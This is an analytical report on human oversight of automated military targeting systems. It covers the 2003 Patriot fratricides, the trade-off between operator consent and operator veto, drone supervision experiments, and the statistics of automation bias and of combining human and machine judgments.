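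The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it fired by itself. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge, a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training, asked other units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to detect it.

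The Ministry of Defence estimates that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the destruction of the aircraft at three minutes, which includes the interceptor's flight. The crew launched, and both airmen died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the crew could not know that it wasn't.

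Both the Ministry of Defence and Scharre say that the Patriot crew decided to launch. Kahn and colleagues also state that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Tornado shootdown was therefore very probably a failure of management by consent. The crew had time to refuse, but almost all their evidence came from the system that had misidentified the aircraft.

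### The F/A-18

After this loss, the Army ordered crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles. Units also kept their launchers on standby, so a battery could track a target but could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. Scharre describes another near-disaster the day after the Tornado was lost, when an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery and knocked out its radar without hurting the crew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

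On 2 April a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The track probably came from interference between the unit's radar and another Patriot radar nearby. Patriot units were spread out along the highway instead of in their usual pattern, which may have made their radars overlap. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 in the same area. His transponder was working, and the Patriot radar showed his jet as an aircraft.

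According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting had kept them from firing. Two interceptors launched as soon as a launcher was ready. As they neared the missile's expected position, they began to search with their own seekers, found the F/A-18 and steered towards it. White saw them coming and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

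The tactical director's order had moved the system from management by consent to management by exception. He didn't realise that it would now fire unless someone vetoed the launch in time. Hawley thinks he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. The arrangement resembled the Aegis key, but the sailors in Scharre's demonstration knew that turning the key would release a missile.

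The MIT slides give a flight time of three to four minutes for an Al Samoud, one of Iraq's ballistic missiles. Detection, the decision and the interceptor's flight would all have to fit within that time.

According to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley instead believes that they fired at a false track and may not have known they had engaged an aircraft. The agreement between two batteries must have reassured the operators, but if the batteries' radars were interfering with each other, the second report was not independent of the first.

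### What the inquiries and Hawley concluded

American investigators treated the Tornado shootdown mainly as an identification failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that they blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the routes given to returning aircraft, and training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms.

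The investigation into the F/A-18 shootdown was harder on the people involved. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

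The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success across the whole campaign. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a few attacks on them. Because enemy missiles were so rare by comparison (a low base rate), a few such errors made up a large share of all engagements. Two of the 11 engagements in Hawley's count hit friendly aircraft.

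The Board also found that the transponder system performed very poorly and that batteries could be "very much alone". It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley agrees that the Army misused automatic mode, but he also thinks it trusted the system naively, prepared crews badly, and never accepted that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one. He had warned of this in a 1992 working paper. After the war, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

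He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Tornado case supports this, because the crew did give their approval but it added almost no protection. He is not confident that training can solve the problem, since people are bad at staying alert for long periods and at quickly regaining situation awareness. If he is right, an operator with a veto is a much weaker safeguard than the formal description of the role suggests.

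### When waiting also kills

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, and the restriction caused no deaths. But if a missile had been three minutes from a crowded camp and approval had taken four, the camp would have been left undefended.

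Hawley accepts this case for management by exception in saturation attacks, when so many missiles arrive together that operators can't cope if they check each one. Captain Galluch, the Aegis commander in Scharre's account, said manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people may also be directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats, and could easily miss a missile.

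Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee safety either. People decided to fire on the Tornado and on the jets near the Gettysburg. At least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The incident is therefore not evidence against automatic ground-based defences.

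The argument from speed holds only if there isn't time for a useful check. The Aegis crew Scharre describes completed a manual shot in under a minute, so a threat that leaves two minutes doesn't by itself justify Auto-Special, unless many such threats arrive together. Poor communications can also make the time too short. The Patriot crew might have recognised the Tornado within their minute if they had had the full air picture.

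Firing without checking must also be better, on average, than waiting. Suppose a track is either a missile that would kill 20 people or a jet with two people aboard, and the interceptor never misses. If only lives count, firing unchecked is better when the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 2 in 22, or about 9 percent. If the track could instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, the number killed when the USS Vincennes shot one down, the chance must exceed 290 in 310, or about 94 percent. These calculations leave out the law and much else, but they show that whether a machine is acceptable depends on what other aircraft might be in the area, as well as on its reliability.

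Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a similar boundary. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and once authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two of his own men, even though all the reports he had agreed with each other. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing or planting a bomb.

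The distinction is sensible, but it relies too much on "structured airspace". Kuwait had published heights and speeds for returning aircraft in 2003, and the Tornado was shot down while following them. The number of friendly or civilian aircraft present and how closely they resemble the threat matter more. An anti-radiation missile descends much like a jet coming in to land, while a ballistic missile's arc is hard to confuse with an aircraft's path. Even a distinctive path gives no protection against a false track, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed.

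The risk also grows with the time a system spends in automatic mode. A battery that stays in automatic mode for weeks exposes every passing aircraft to the machine's errors. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic settings active, as long as he had tested them and could switch them on within seconds. A crew that does this exposes friendly aircraft to those errors only during an attack, when a track is most likely to be hostile.

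Few targets on land meet these conditions. A truck with a missile launcher may drive away while an operator checks it, and that can lead to deaths later, but the danger is less immediate than from a missile already in the air. Buildings don't move, so the school in Minab would still have been there after a 20-minute check.

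## Which role gives the best results when they are compared directly?

Researchers can compare the roles in an experiment by giving people the same task under several of them. An accident such as the loss of the Tornado happens with the crew in only one role, so it can't show which role would have prevented the most errors. A few experiments have compared roles using simulated drones that search for targets or attack them.

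One of the earliest direct comparisons favoured management by consent. In a 2002 article in the journal *Presence*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 participants supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software that helped them was either always correct or correct 95 percent of the time. In their 2007 review of research on supervising several drones at once, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that management by consent seemed to give the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. Rebensky and colleagues relay a plausible explanation, that manual control gave participants no relief from their workload, while management by exception let them "slack off" until it was too late to deal with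 a problem.

Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up experiment found no difference between the levels. Yet the 2007 review, which they also co-wrote, cites both experiments as evidence that consent is better than exception. If the follow-up did find no difference, it failed to replicate the earlier advantage of consent.

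With a long veto window, the operator can answer every proposal, much as under management by consent. An experiment comparing consent with management by exception could therefore find a large difference or none, depending on how long the machine waits. That wait varies a great deal between studies. Cummings and Mitchell gave participants up to 30 seconds to stop an action, while the "veto" condition of Rebensky and colleagues had no window, since participants could only correct the drone's label afterwards.

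Cummings and Mitchell also object that the 2002 and 2004 experiments used one level of automation for the whole job, which included both navigating the drones and managing the mission. Management by consent may have helped with only one of these tasks, and the overall scores can't show which.

Management by consent does not always keep people alert either. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 project by Dunlap and others in which armed drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators got used to accepting them automatically. As a result, more objects that were not targets were destroyed at the higher levels of automation.

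### Four drones and four levels of help

The experiment by Rebensky and colleagues is the most useful comparison for target identification, because participants had to label what the drones found and each participant worked at all four levels. In each five-minute mission, participants searched for enemy soldiers along several routes and then chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. The order of the conditions varied between participants so that practice would not favour any one condition.

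The drones were about 92 percent reliable at both finding and labelling targets. In each mission, they missed two targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. In the manual condition, they found targets but did not label them. The researchers told participants to expect roughly one error in ten.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
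| Workload score (higher is worse) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Participants' rating of effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto both gave significantly better accuracy, lower workload and lower stress than manual work or advice. Advice was hardly better than manual work, and participants complained that they still had to look at every picture and choose every category themselves. One said they would "have to trust the drone" when there was no time to check.

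The researchers found no significant difference between consent and veto in accuracy, workload or stress. Accuracy differed by about half a percentage point, or one target in every seven missions. These results give no reason to prefer either role, though 41 people may be too few to reveal a small difference.

Part of the improvement also came from the machine. Each mission contained 26 targets, of which the drones found 24 and missed two. A participant in the veto condition who did nothing would have finished with 22 correct labels, or about 85 percent, which matches the average for people who did all the labelling by hand. The veto score of 88.5 percent implies that participants corrected about one of the drones' four errors, after subtracting any errors they added. Participants in the consent condition did only slightly better. By this estimate, people in both roles caught fewer than half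 of the errors, even though the researchers had warned them that errors would occur.

Rebensky and colleagues nevertheless recommend consent, calling it the "sweet spot" between human involvement and performance. They base this mainly on counts of the errors participants caught and the routes they chose. Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected under veto than in any other condition, and they found fewer of the missed targets than they did even in the manual condition. The researchers interpret this as complacency, which would fit a system that marks each label as "solved" before anyone looks at it.

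The counts are suggestive, but Rebensky and colleagues did not report significance tests for them, and each condition had only 82 mislabelled targets, two for each participant. They also describe these errors inconsistently. In their results, they write that uncorrected labels became more common as automation increased, which would make advice the best condition for catching them. In their discussion, they write that consent was the best condition for this.

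The route choices don't clearly favour consent either. One participant chose the wrong route under consent, two under veto, none with advice and four in the manual condition. Even the largest gap, between manual and advice, could easily be chance. If those two conditions were equally good, all four errors would fall in the same condition about one time in eight.

The wording of the messages and the removal of outliers may also have affected the comparison. Rebensky and colleagues acknowledge that the word "thinks" in the advice messages may have encouraged participants to doubt the drone, whereas the messages under consent used "marked". They also removed six people as outliers because of their trust ratings or the number of photographs they took by hand, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. Those six may have been among the people who relied on the drones most or checked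 them most, who matter in a study of complacency.

Participants rated consent highest for effectiveness, although the difference from veto was not significant. Several liked being able to confirm a category that was already selected. A pre-selected category saves effort in reconnaissance, where the result is a mark on a map. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that advice might suit missile strikes better, which is reasonable, but their experiment included no strikes.

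### Drones that fire

In Cummings and Mitchell's study, participants supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Planners had already chosen the targets, so participants did not have to identify vehicles. They had to keep each drone on schedule, have it arm and fire in the right period, and react when the situation changed. The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, with three assigned to each level of support.

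The four levels differed mainly in what the computer did with the schedule:

- **Manual:** a table listed each drone's next targets and deadlines.
- **Passive:** a coloured timeline replaced the table.
- **Active:** the timeline also highlighted periods when the participant was likely to be overloaded, and the computer recommended changes to the schedule.
- **Super-active:** the timeline had no recommendations, but the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed the action.

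Every participant completed a quieter session with seven unexpected events and a busier one with 13. In the quieter session, the level of support made no significant difference to the overall score. In the busier one, the super-active version, which used management by exception, scored highest, the active version scored lowest, and the manual and passive versions fell in between. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the full account of the experiment, that the difference between the super-active and active versions was statistically significant.

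The active version seems to have failed because of its design. Participants could ask permission to attack a target later. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment always failed. The display highlighted possible problems far in the future, which encouraged participants to rearrange the whole schedule. They requested many delays, often too late, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

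Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as management by consent and contrast its poor result with the success of consent in 2002. But participants using it still had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, and Cummings and Mitchell elsewhere place it at level 4 of the ten-level scale. By this report's definitions it is decision support, so the experiment did not test management by consent. Its result is a warning about badly designed recommendations and doesn't contradict the 2002 finding.

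The experiment also measured wrongful attacks. During each session, chat messages with an audio alert cancelled some targets. Participants still destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. The super-active group destroyed more of these than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception produced automation bias, because participants let the computer fire without comparing its plan with the latest orders.

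That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues report that the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). The manual group also destroyed more cancelled targets than the two middle groups. Its members fired every weapon themselves, so leaving the firing to the computer can't explain their mistakes.

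Participants in both groups may have missed or forgotten the messages. Both groups were slower than the other two to answer questions in the same chat window, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. This is easy to explain for the manual group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the super-active group had to work hard to keep up with a mission it was no longer carrying out by hand. Management by exception may therefore take more effort than one would expect from the small number of button presses.

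The super-active group appeared to understand the current situation best, probably because its members had more time to watch the screens, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. The source of these scores is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell attribute them to participants' answers to questions in the chat window, but according to the full report, the researchers had dropped those answers as unreliable and used an observer's ratings instead.

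With only three people at each level of automation, one person's habits could noticeably change a group's result. In the busier sessions, one overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four drones, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. This difference in strategy may have affected the results as much as the differences in automation did.

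### An aid that the operator can switch off

*Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Prabhala and Gallimore, 2004) examined a different kind of control, over when an aid is switched on. Twelve volunteers supervised three drones and had to distinguish friendly targets from enemy ones in sensor images. An aid that labelled the targets was always on, always off, or available for participants to switch on and off as they liked. Results were best when participants could switch the aid on and off themselves.

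| When the aid was right half the time | Correct | Not identified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 89.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Always on | 85.6% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Participant's choice | about 96% | about 1% | about 2% |

Each mission contained 18 targets, so the lead over manual work was little more than one target per mission. With the aid always on, participants overlooked fewer targets than with no aid but gave more than twice as many wrong labels.

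Participants seem to have mostly ignored the permanent aid's labels, rather than trusting them too much as Prabhala and Gallimore suggest. They were correct 86.1 percent of the time when the aid was right and 85.2 percent when it was wrong. If they had been copying its answers, they would have done much worse when it was wrong. Ignoring the labels was sensible, because the aid was no more accurate than chance. The labels may instead have distracted participants or left them less time to study the images.

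The benefit of choice is also hard to explain. When participants switched the aid off, they were correct about 96 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when they had no aid, although the task was supposedly the same. They may have switched it off when the images were easy or the workload was light. Making the choice may also have kept them more attentive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

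These conditions differed in when help was available, and the participant remained responsible for the action in all of them. The experiment therefore doesn't favour decision support, consent or exception. It does suggest that letting operators turn off a poor aid is better than forcing it on them.

Later research for the US Air Force gives more modest support for operator choice. In one experiment summarised in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), participants either set the level of automation for analysing images themselves or had a computer adjust it according to their performance. Those who set the level themselves were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer to analyse the images, perhaps because managing the automation was extra work.

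Participants' choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted participants preferred the highest level of automation, in which they responded only to veto the software's recommendation, while less extraverted participants preferred to give consent. A preference for one role is therefore weak evidence that the role is better for the task. An armed force that let operators choose their role might end up with different safeguards on different shifts.

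Ruff and Calhoun found that the level of automation used for one task can affect performance on another. In one experiment, participants assigned new jobs to drones and then changed their routes. They worked faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up suggested that mixed levels made it harder to remember what the machine was doing. This complicates advice to automate identification heavily while keeping the decision to attack manual. That combination may still be right, but an operator who moves constantly between the two tasks could lose track of which checks the machine has made.

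### Better routine performance and slower recovery

The drone experiments are small, so it helps to look at other kinds of supervision. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier experiments. They found that as machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

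This result is based on the degree of automation, a measure that combines how much the machine does with which stage of the task it does. The degree is low for software that highlights a vehicle and high for software that fires at it. The pattern resembles Rovira and colleagues' findings on wrong recommendations from fairly reliable software.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning object that realistic simulators do not reliably show this trade-off. They tested operators in a simulated nuclear power plant, which is much more complex than most laboratory tasks. Trained operators there have established procedures and many sources of information, and these may matter more than the level of any one automated function. If so, experiments with students and simple tasks may exaggerate the danger of high automation in a professional command post.

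In a reply, Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the power plant experiment was not a proper test because, among other faults, it didn't measure routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect. Both sides have a point, since failing to find the effect in a few professionals doesn't rule it out, and experiments on students can't establish that it occurs in professionals, however many there are.

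*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and had a large sample, but its 204 participants were undergraduates rather than professionals. They acted as air traffic controllers and had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant had to work out which pairs were really in danger. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude by itself and logged the action. In both groups, the software dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which participants had to find and resolve.

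Neither version gave better results on every measure. Participants with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. Those with the less automated version made more false alarms, intervening between aircraft that would have passed safely.

Participants in this simulation evidently had enough time to absorb the delay, but an operator with a ten-second veto window would not. The comparison with targeting is only rough, because the software in the experiment failed by doing nothing, much as a targeting system might miss an incoming missile. Griffiths and colleagues did not test the opposite failure, in which the machine starts a wrong action and a person has to notice and stop it.

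They also asked participants every three minutes about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. People were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. Their odds of resolving one were 1.36 times higher for each point their trust rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. This doesn't fit the simple idea that people miss failures because they trust the machine too much. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down, but the new experiment did not reproduce that result. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it comes from learning where the machine tends to fail.

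The comparison covered software that helps people find problems and software that acts on them, but not software that waits for approval before acting. It therefore can't show whether management by consent works better than management by exception. Like the meta-analysis, it does support caution about handing over a whole task.

### The targeting experiments side by side

Only the first two experiments in the table compared management by consent with a more automated role. Of these two, only the first tested management by exception with a chance to intervene before the system acted.

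| Experiment | Sample | Task | Machine's reliability | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | 12 | Supervise one, two or four drones | 95% or 100% | Consent did better than manual control and exception | Small sample, and the follow-up may have found no difference |
| Rebensky and colleagues | 41, after exclusions | Label soldiers found by four drones and choose a safe route | About 92% for finding and for labelling | Consent and veto did better than manual work and advice, with no significant difference between them | "Veto" meant correcting a label afterwards, with no deadline |
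| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, three at each level | Keep four armed drones on schedule and avoid cancelled targets | No overall figure, but the software could attack cancelled targets | Exception scored highest in the busy session, with no significant difference in wrongful attacks | Tiny groups and no consent condition |
| Prabhala and Gallimore | 12 | Tell friendly targets from enemy ones with three drones | 50% or 75% | An aid that participants could switch on and off did best | Reliability changed together with the mix of friendly and enemy targets, and authority to act did not vary |

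## How does the machine's accuracy change the person's performance?

In the experiments that compared roles, the machines' accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and a difference that large can matter more than the choice of role. Accuracy determines how many errors reach the operator and affects how carefully the operator looks for them.

Suppose a machine examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. It correctly flags 90 percent of the real targets and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the other objects. The operator receives 140 alerts, of which 45 are correct and 95 are false. An operator who catches 80 percent of the false alarms still leaves 19 false targets on the list. One who catches only 40 percent leaves 57, more than the number of real targets.

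| Machine's false-alarm rate | False targets flagged | Left if the operator catches 80% | Left if the operator catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 19 | 57 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

A machine with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent leaves an average of 9.5 false targets per batch even if the operator catches none. A careless operator with this machine therefore leaves fewer false targets on the list than a careful one with the 10 percent machine. But the human check adds much less with the better machine. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the operator removes fewer than eight false targets from its list, compared with 76 from the worse machine's.

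A smaller improvement in the machine can result in more false targets than before. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, but the operator relaxes after seeing fewer errors and catches only 50 percent of them instead of 80. About 24 false targets remain, up from 19. The new machine reduces the total only if the operator still catches more than 60 percent of the errors.

Operators also reject some correct alerts. If they reject one real target in ten, they lose 4.5 of the 45, far fewer than the 76 false targets they remove. With the 1 percent machine and a catch rate of 40 percent, they remove 3.8 false targets but lose 4.5 real ones, so the check increases the number of errors. It may still be worth having, because attacking a school bus is a far worse mistake than letting a tank go.

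People also have trouble finding rare targets, because they tend to miss things they seldom see. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, tested whether an automated aid would help. The aid made participants better at telling the two kinds of case apart, but less efficient.

### Combining two judges

Combining a person's judgment with a machine's should in theory give better results than either alone. Researchers calculate the expected improvement using sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a person or machine can tell targets from non-targets.

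Suppose a judge gives every object a score for how much it looks like a target. The scores of real targets form one bell curve and the scores of other objects form another, usually with some overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and a sensitivity of zero means the judge is guessing. The judge also needs a threshold, the score above which an object counts as a target.

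Sensitivity can be calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The machine that flags 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of other objects has a sensitivity of about 2.6. Its designers could cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent by raising the threshold, but it would then flag only about 30 of the 50 real targets. To keep 45 hits at that false-alarm rate, they would need a machine with a sensitivity of about 3.6.

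Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the best possible way to combine two judges whose errors are independent. Each judge reports a score, and the team takes a weighted average that gives more weight to the more sensitive judge. The joint sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squares:

d′(joint) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

If the person's sensitivity is 1.5 and the machine's is 2.0, their combined sensitivity is √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets and a neutral threshold, the person alone would be right 77 percent of the time, the machine alone 84 percent and the two together 89 percent.

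The weights given to the person's and the machine's judgments matter most when one is much better than the other. If the person's sensitivity is 1 and the machine's is 3, the best weights give a combined sensitivity of 3.2, but equal weights give 2.8, which is worse than the machine alone.

The formula changes if the two judges tend to make the same errors. With a correlation of r between their errors, the best joint sensitivity is:

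d′(joint) = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r·d′₁·d′₂) / (1 − r²)]

If the person's sensitivity is 1.5, the machine's is 2.0 and the correlation is 0.5, the team's sensitivity is √(3.25 / 0.75), or about 2.1. The team is then right 85 percent of the time, barely more often than the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.75, the team's sensitivity is exactly 2.0, the same as the machine's, so the person adds nothing.

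People and machines that view the same image are likely to make the same errors. Smoke or a camouflage net hides the same details from both, and the shape of an inflatable tank can mislead both. The software may also have learned mistakes from the people who labelled its training images. An operator who has a radio intercept or a view from another angle is more likely to be right when the machine is wrong. Researchers can use past cases to estimate how far the errors overlap. For example, the model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* learns the correlation between the person's scores and the machine's from data.

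### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against this ideal in three experiments with 113 adults. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, sometimes with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. They knew how reliable the aid was, and after each image they learned whether their answer was correct.

In the first experiment, participants were right about 84 percent of the time without the aid and 90 percent with it. They would have reached 93 percent by copying the aid every time, and about 96 percent by combining their own judgments with the aid's in the best possible way. The other two experiments had similar results, although participants in one of them gained or lost points with each answer. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven possible strategies and found that participants did about as well as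 someone who defers to the aid in a random 93 percent of disagreements. But their pattern of yes and no answers did not fit that strategy closely, so they were probably using another, equally inefficient strategy.

People seem to combine their judgments better with each other than with a machine. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people working with an equally sensitive aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

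Researchers have also tested professionals on military images, which are much closer to targeting than coloured dots are. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues had 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force search radar images for targets. Radar images don't look like photographs and are hard to read. Each image contained between 10 and 18 objects, some of them targets, and the aid drew red rectangles around the objects it identified as targets.

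Setter and colleagues use "reliability" unusually, to mean the share of the aid's red rectangles that contained real targets. The aid's reliability was 80, 50 or 33 percent, and the analysts knew which level applied. The figures below compare the analysts' work with and without the rectangles.

| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets marked, without and with the aid | Non-targets marked, without and with the aid |
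|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

The analysts found more targets with the best aid but also marked more non-targets. With the worst aid, they marked fewer of both. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect their sensitivity. Their threshold changed instead, and they were more willing to call an object a target when they believed the aid was good.

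This response is sensible to an extent, and Setter and colleagues suggest that results could improve if the aid gave a separate confidence level for each object. But with the worst aid, the analysts found 14 fewer targets in every hundred than without it. They could have avoided this loss by ignoring the rectangles. The experiment was small, and the analysts' results without the aid varied a lot between sets of images, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

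### When the aid is wrong and when it is right

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) measured how often people err when a combat identification aid is wrong and when it is right. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, and the others had an aid that was correct about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

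In the study, "misuse" means automation bias and "disuse" means algorithm aversion. The probability of misuse was 0.27, compared with 0.13 for disuse, and misuse was more common whatever the aid's reliability.

These figures give the chance of an error in each kind of case. An accurate aid is right in many more cases, so there are more opportunities for disuse. If these average rates applied at every level of reliability, participants using the 90 percent aid would make 27 errors in 1,000 slides through misuse and 117 through disuse. That total of 144 is more than the 100 errors the aid would make alone. With the 60 percent aid, participants would make 186 errors, fewer than half of the 400 the aid would make alone.

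The calculation is rough, because the rates probably changed with the machine's reliability. Some of the errors counted as misuse must have been the participants' own, since a person working alone can also overlook a camouflaged soldier. But the calculation shows that an army can't tell which failing does more harm without knowing how often its machine is wrong.

Bad advice can also change whom soldiers shoot at. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 American military police officers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system. The system was either always right or right 60 percent of the time. Its reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, but not how many threats they missed.

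### Is there a minimum useful accuracy?

Researchers often cite 70 percent as the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good, a figure from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure and repeats their analysis with a different method.

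Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. In every study, participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a positive score if the aid significantly improved performance, a negative score if it significantly harmed it, and zero otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

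Rein and colleagues objected that this scoring depends heavily on sample size, because a trivial difference can be significant in a large study and a big difference can be nonsignificant in a small one. They instead measured the size of each effect, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero effect at 65 percent accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent.

The evidence for any threshold is weak. People did worse with the aid in only two of the 12 studies, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, the line would have no crossing point. Results also varied widely at similar levels of reliability. An aid that was right 67 percent of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial search task, while one right 64 percent of the time made drone operators worse at their other duties. The only combat identification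 study among the 12 found that an aid helped at 75 percent reliability and helped more at 88 percent, though only the benefit at 88 percent was statistically significant.

Reliability also depends on what counts as a success. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65 percent mark only if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored. A target recognition system that scans a mostly empty landscape could pass in the same way.

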